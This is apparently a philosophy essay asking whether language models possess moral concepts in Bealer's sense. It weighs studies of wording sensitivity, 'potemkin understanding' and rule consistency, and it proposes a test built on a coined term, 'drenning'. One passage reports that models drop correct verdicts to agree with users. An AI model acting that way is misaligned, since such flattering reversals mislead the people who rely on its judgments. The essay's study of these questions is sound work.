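The researchers wrote each situation at five levels of seriousness, and worded each level in five ways without changing any morally relevant fact. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. For eight of the nine models, changing only the wording of at least one situation changed how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points. The largest difference was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost always acted with one wording and almost never with another.

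Libert and colleagues consider two explanations. A model might have a settled policy that its sensitivity to wording partly hides, or it might have no policy at all. The second explanation would support the view that models have no attitudes toward moral propositions. However, the models also responded to the stakes. Claude Sonnet recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when it cost very little, and in 2% when it would have cost half of the customer's monthly pension. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that models represent moral themes internally. Researchers could use a simple formula to tell from a model's internal activity which kind of moral concern a text raised.

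Neither result proves that models have beliefs, since a thermometer also carries information without believing anything. The instability doesn't prove that they lack beliefs either, because the study recorded what models did rather than what they judged to be wrong, and people sometimes act erratically despite firm beliefs. The study also used close cases by design. The results are good evidence that most of these models had no settled view about at least one of the three situations, but the models could still have other moral beliefs.

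### Borrowed concepts

If a model can have attitudes, it might still owe its moral concepts entirely to people, for example to how they talk about it. People say that a model "thinks" a promise matters, much as a dog owner says that the dog believes the family is going on holiday. If such practices determine what counts as belief, the model has the belief, and Bealer would say that it possesses the concept nominally. Unlike with dogs, though, people don't agree about when to talk this way about models, and many who say a model "thinks" would take it back if asked whether they meant it. So a model gets the concept this way only if people settle on attributing such beliefs to it.

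A model might also depend on human writers as Putnam depends on experts to tell beeches from elms. In 2024, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued that a model's words may refer to things in the world even if the model has only dealt with text. The text has a history that connects it to those things, and many philosophers think such a history is enough for an ordinary speaker's words to refer. For example, someone can talk about Aristotle because of a chain of speakers that goes back to him.

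This is a good argument about reference, but nominal possession also requires the attitudes. The word "arthritis" in a printed dictionary refers to arthritis, but the dictionary has no concepts. If a model has the attitudes, its dependence on human writers can help explain why they concern wrongness and not some similar property.

Bealer lists four things that theories of concepts appeal to: a concept's role in a person's beliefs, causal links to the environment, ties to a community, and how natural the concept is. He thinks a finished account would need them all. A language model does well on the first and third, because it connects "wrong" to "blame", "excuse" and "apology" much as people do, and it learned these connections from a human community. Its causal links are weaker, because they run through people who saw or suffered cruelty and wrote about it.

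However, a model depends on people differently from Burge's patient. He gives up his claim about his thigh because a doctor corrects him, and he wants to use the word "arthritis" as doctors do. Models often give way too, but Libert and colleagues cite evidence that, to agree with the user, they change verdicts they should have kept. A model that drops a correct verdict whenever someone objects is not deferring to experts, so it is less clear that it is trying to meet a shared standard. But on Greenberg's view, a speaker can be subject to a standard without being good at meeting it, and people do treat a model's mistake about primes as a mistake about primes.

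If we grant that models have beliefs, nominal possession is therefore the safest answer, but it is also the least useful because it gives no reason to trust a model's moral statements.

### Correct definitions and wrong uses

If a model has the concept at least nominally, the next question is how well it understands it. One test is to ask for a definition. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works for people because human misunderstandings follow patterns. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in every haiku. So a few well-chosen questions can show whether a person understands. If models misunderstand in other ways, they could answer those questions correctly without understanding the concept. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding",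 after the fake villages of Russian legend.

Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the researchers asked the model to use the concept in three ways.

| Task | Wrong answers after a correct definition |
|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | about 28% (guessing would give 50%) |
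| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the word rhymed, GPT-4o said no.

The last answer matters most for Bealer's categories because GPT-4o's answers about the rhyme don't fit any single idea of what a rhyme scheme is. Burge's patient, by contrast, consistently applies one mistaken idea of arthritis, and the person in the contract case has one gap. Mancoridis and colleagues tested for such inconsistency by asking models to produce an example or a counterexample of a concept, then asking in a separate conversation whether it was an example. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so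 about 32% of the time. This inconsistency differs from both a stable error and a simple gap, but Bealer's informal definition can still cover it, since it excludes possessing a concept "in any other weak such way".

None of the study's concepts was moral, and it had no human comparison group, although the researchers say that people who understood the concepts would not have made such mistakes. Developers have since replaced all seven models with much better ones. No one seems to have repeated the experiment on those, but *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted it to visual puzzles and tested five newer models. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids and how a hidden rule changes them. The models applied the rule correctly to a new grid 63% to 89% of the time, but they passed all five of the paper's other tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Those tests included writing a program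 for the rule, spotting grids that broke it and working backward from a result.

Passing five tests is harder than passing one, so some of this drop is unsurprising. It is more telling that the newer models still contradicted rules they had stated correctly. Beger and colleagues found that when a model wrote a correct program for the rule but made a mistake on another test, the mistaken answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time.

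Such failures need not come from poor understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the distinction between competence, which is an underlying ability, and performance, which is how someone uses that ability on a particular occasion. A child with the ability may still fail a test because she misunderstands the question's wording. Ruth, who mistook 91 for a prime, had the competence and only needed to work the problem out on paper. Beger and colleagues generally ran the models at low reasoning effort, so some of the models' mistakes may be like Ruth's.

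Incomplete understanding is also harder to recognize in a model, because a model rarely answers "don't know" when a person would. In Libert and colleagues' scenario about the financial company, six of the nine models gave opposite responses to the same text close to half the time. Anyone who saw only one response would have taken it for a considered decision. If thinking longer produced a consistent answer, the models' cognitive conditions would explain the earlier inconsistency. If their responses stayed evenly divided however long they thought, that would be good evidence of incomplete understanding, unless the case has no answer.

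### Beliefs learned by rote

A language model resembles the student who memorized a trusted textbook about water more than it resembles Burge's patient. Bealer says that such a student acquires "rote beliefs (based on texts he trusts)" and that these can exist alongside gaps or mistakes in his intuitions.

In a moral version, a student memorizes a book on the ethics of promising. He can recite that breaking a promise is wrong even if nobody suffers, and give the standard arguments. But when he hears about the man and his brother, nothing seems wrong to him, and he doesn't notice that the principle applies.

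Models sometimes behave like this student. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites research on what it calls "moral hypocrisy", a gap between the abstract principles that models endorse and their judgments about particular cases. Mancoridis and colleagues found failures of the same form, in which models define a concept correctly but use it wrongly.

But the comparison isn't exact. The student trusts his book, while a model in the first stage of training learns to predict everything in its collection, including sermons, racist pamphlets and the speeches of fictional murderers, without learning to believe any of it. The later stage, in which developers reward some verdicts and discourage others, is more like learning from a trusted text. Models also give sensible answers about cases no one has described, which someone who had only memorized sentences could not do.

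The larger difference is that a model may have nothing that corresponds to intuitions. Bealer's student has them, and his problem is that his beliefs don't affect them. A model's principles and its verdicts on cases come from the same training. If they conflict, its principles may be rote while its verdicts express its real grasp, or both may be rote and learned from different writers.

Bealer adds in a footnote that beliefs match intuitions closely only if they rest on intuitions as evidence. Many of the moral verdicts in a model's training text do, because people wrote down how cases struck them. But the intuitions were those people's, so when a model repeats such a verdict, its answer is like secondhand testimony. The answer may still be useful, since it draws on more people than anyone could consult. But a philosopher whose intuition matches a model's verdict shouldn't count the model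 as independent confirmation, because it may have learned the verdict from people like her.

### The case for determinate possession

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* judges that the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. If ordinary people can understand wrongness, this is some reason to think these models can too. Bealer's definition doesn't mention a brain, a body or a childhood. A model's present mistakes don't exclude it either, just as Clara's mistakes about 1 and 2 didn't exclude her.

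The table applies each requirement to a model, on the assumption that the concept of wrongness doesn't depend on the environment.

| Requirement | In the model's favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Nominal possession:** it has attitudes toward propositions about wrongness | It has states that guide its answers and actions somewhat as beliefs do | They may respond to wording as much as to what the words mean |
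| **Correctness:** any moral verdict it could settle on for good is true | It can find counterexamples and withdraw a claim | It might settle on errors that are common in its training text |
| **Completeness:** it could settle every true identity of the form "being wrong is being A" | It can compare theories across a huge range of cases | It might never settle on an answer |
| **Truth absorption:** it could believe further truths without changing how it understands wrongness | It can use new facts that a user tells it | Truths it learns through more training might change how it understands wrongness |

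An advocate who answers each objection by describing a better model, as Bealer describes a better thinker, shows only that determinate possession might be possible for some model. To show that an existing model has it, the advocate would need evidence that this model's own way of understanding would lead to the truth, and nobody has such evidence.

A separate difficulty is that Bealer requires the thinker to build her theory from intuitions, which he takes to be conscious episodes. If no model is conscious, no model has ever had one. That alone doesn't settle the matter, because the definition concerns intuitions that a thinker could have. A person in dreamless sleep isn't having any intuitions either, but she still understands what wrongness is.

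The question is then whether a model could acquire conscious seemings while keeping its present way of understanding. Bealer would let an epistemic counterpart stand in for the model, but counterparts' situations must be alike from the inside, and if a model isn't conscious, its situation isn't like anything from the inside. Then either it has no counterparts, or everything that isn't conscious, including a pocket calculator, is in the same situation. Applying the definition would require comparing thinkers in some other way, perhaps by how their internal states interact, and Bealer gives no such account.

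Consciousness also affects what evidence a model could have. Bealer compares the guesses of his telepathic creature to those of people with blindsight, who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can often guess correctly what is there. Suppose a model without conscious seemings always gave correct moral verdicts because of its training. By Bealer's standard, those verdicts would be like the creature's guesses and would give the model itself no basic evidence about morality. People could still use them as evidence, as they use a calculator's results, if they had reason to think the model reliable.

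Many readers will find the demand for consciousness too strict, especially if they agree with Williamson that intuitions are only inclinations to believe. If the definition requires belief instead of intuition, as Bealer's critics suggested, a model may qualify without being conscious. But that definition has to exclude beliefs a thinker has merely taken from others, and it is hard to say which beliefs a model has worked out for itself. The same is true of people, who learn most of their morality from parents and friends.

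If a disposition to judge is enough, models plainly qualify, since they are disposed to call some acts wrong and others not. But so would a table that paired every possible question with an answer, and nobody would say that the table understood anything. A defender would have to add a condition on where the dispositions come from, for example that the model's view of a case guides its verdict, its excuses for the agent and its advice. Potemkin-style tests are relevant because they check whether different uses of a concept are consistent.

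### Training and the mode of understanding

Bealer imagines a tribe whose minds are improved by drugs or surgery. The closest equivalent for a language model is further training, which adjusts billions of numbers inside it. Nothing marks which of these numbers make the model intelligent and which make up its grasp of wrongness, so it is hard to tell whether training has improved the model's cognitive conditions or replaced its way of understanding.

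Suppose that a model says that if someone is permitted to do something, it is always somewhat wrong to try to stop them. Its developers could then do several things, which would count differently:

- They could give it more time to reason before it answers. If it then thought of the football defender and withdrew the principle, it would have corrected itself as Stratton-Lake did, which would be good evidence that it already understood permission fairly well.
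- They could train it only on mathematics and programming. If it then found the counterexample, the most natural explanation would be that its cognitive conditions had improved.
- They could reward it for rejecting the principle. Even if it always did so afterward, its earlier grasp of permission would deserve no credit. They might have given it a new understanding, as a doctor might give Burge's patient, or only a new rote belief.

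The title of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) suggests that a model might already be able to reason after the first stage of training, and that later training mostly teaches it when to do so. If so, the later training is more like waking someone up than teaching them a concept. One habit the paper describes is self-checking, in which a model stops to check whether the previous step was correct. A thinker who acquires this habit may find errors in her moral views without learning anything new about morality.

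Developers usually do several of these things at once, but researchers could separate the effects by making copies of one model and giving each copy a different kind of general training, with no moral material. If the copies all moved toward the same verdicts on hard moral cases, that would suggest that the original had a determinate grasp of the concepts, which better reasoning brought out. If the verdicts scattered, the original probably lacked that grasp. Agreement would not show that the verdicts were true, because every copy would have inherited the same errors from the original training text.

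### Why mathematics is different

In 2026, models proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Mathematicians could confirm some of these proofs with a proof checker, a program that tests every step against fixed rules. A proof that passes is correct even if the model that wrote it understood nothing, so mathematicians can accept the theorem without deciding whether the model possesses the concept of a number.

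A proof checker could also meet Bealer's condition for a priori knowledge from computers, because it applies a small set of rules that logicians can examine and show to be sound. Nobody could realistically do this for a language model, so the model's output alone would not meet his condition.

*MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in models, starts from the observation that mathematics and coding problems, unlike moral ones, often have objectively correct answers. Many philosophers think that moral questions have such answers too. What moral questions plainly lack is an agreed way to check them. Suppose that a model offers this argument about the man and his brother:

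1. It is always somewhat wrong to break a promise without a good excuse.
2. He broke a promise without a good excuse.
3. Therefore, he did something somewhat wrong.

A checker could confirm that the conclusion follows, but not that the first premise is true, and followers of Sidgwick and Moore would reject that premise. Mathematicians also rely on unproved axioms, but they largely agree about which ones to use and can say exactly which ones a theorem depends on. They still need some understanding of their own to check that the formal statement expresses the conjecture they had in mind, and in ethics nearly everything depends on judgments of that kind.

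Developers can reward a model for proofs that a checker accepts, so it can become better at mathematics than its teachers, but for moral questions they usually have to reward verdicts that people approve of. If those people share a mistake, training will tend to preserve it. Comparing the model's verdicts with public opinion afterward would not expose the mistake, because the model learned from the same public.

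A model's success in mathematics is still relevant to Bealer's definition because it suggests that the model's cognitive conditions are very good, at least for that kind of reasoning. This makes it harder to attribute the model's moral errors to limited intelligence. But mathematical success provides little evidence about whether the model understands wrongness, since even a brilliant logician may misunderstand the concept of arthritis.

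### A test with a newly coined moral term

The woman with the journal suggests a way to test a model's grasp of a moral concept without relying on verdicts it may have memorized. Researchers could invent a word, such as "drenning", and teach it only through examples. An heir who learns that her grandfather stole a painting, and keeps it, is drenning. An heir who gives it back isn't. Neither is the thief, because the wrong was his own. In every example, the person knows where the benefit came from, so the word could stand for either of two properties:

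- **narrow:** knowingly keeping a benefit that came from someone else's wrongdoing
- **broad:** keeping such a benefit, whether or not one knows where it came from

The decisive case is a woman who hangs a stolen painting in her hall for forty years and never finds out. The test could go as follows:

1. Show the model twenty labeled stories in each of many separate conversations, varying their order and wording.
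2. In each conversation, ask the model to define the word, sort new stories, write an example and change a story so that it no longer counts as drenning.
3. Ask about the woman who never finds out.
4. Give the model more time, more cases and new distinctions, such as the one between being to blame and owing something, and see whether its verdict settles.
5. Object to the verdict with a bad argument, and see whether the model abandons it.

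Researchers could not use their own definition to mark the answer about the woman right or wrong, because the examples fit both properties. Beger and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their puzzles, where a grid that breaks the intended rule may follow another rule that fits the examples equally well. Researchers would instead need to check whether the verdict in each conversation fits the model's other uses of the word there. Two conversations could reasonably end with different verdicts, just as two women who each coined "multigon" in a private journal could reach different verdicts.

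If the verdict kept changing within a conversation, or contradicted the model's own definition, the model would probably have no definite concept of drenning. If the verdict changed only when researchers reworded the story, the model would be responding to the wrong features of the case. The best result would be for the model to notice that its examples had never included an ignorant heir, reach a verdict with reasons, correct its earlier definition to fit that verdict, and resist the bad argument. Such a model would be much more like the woman with the journal than like the student who memorized a book.

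To interpret the results, researchers would need to give human volunteers the same test under the same conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that people often get instructions and practice trials in such comparisons, while models get neither. If the volunteers also contradicted themselves about the ignorant heir, the same failure in a model would prove much less.

Even the best result would leave much unsettled, because the new word "drenning" might name an old idea. People have long argued about whether it is acceptable to profit from injustice, so the model might translate the word into a familiar phrase and repeat what others have written. Researchers could make this less likely by inventing a stranger property, but that property would also be less like a moral concept.

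The test also couldn't establish a priori stability, or show whether anything consciously seems true to the model. And a model could sort cases of drenning perfectly without understanding that drenning might be wrong in any way. Researchers could ask it whether drenning is always at least somewhat wrong, but that would test the model's grasp of wrongness, and they have no set of correct answers to check that against.
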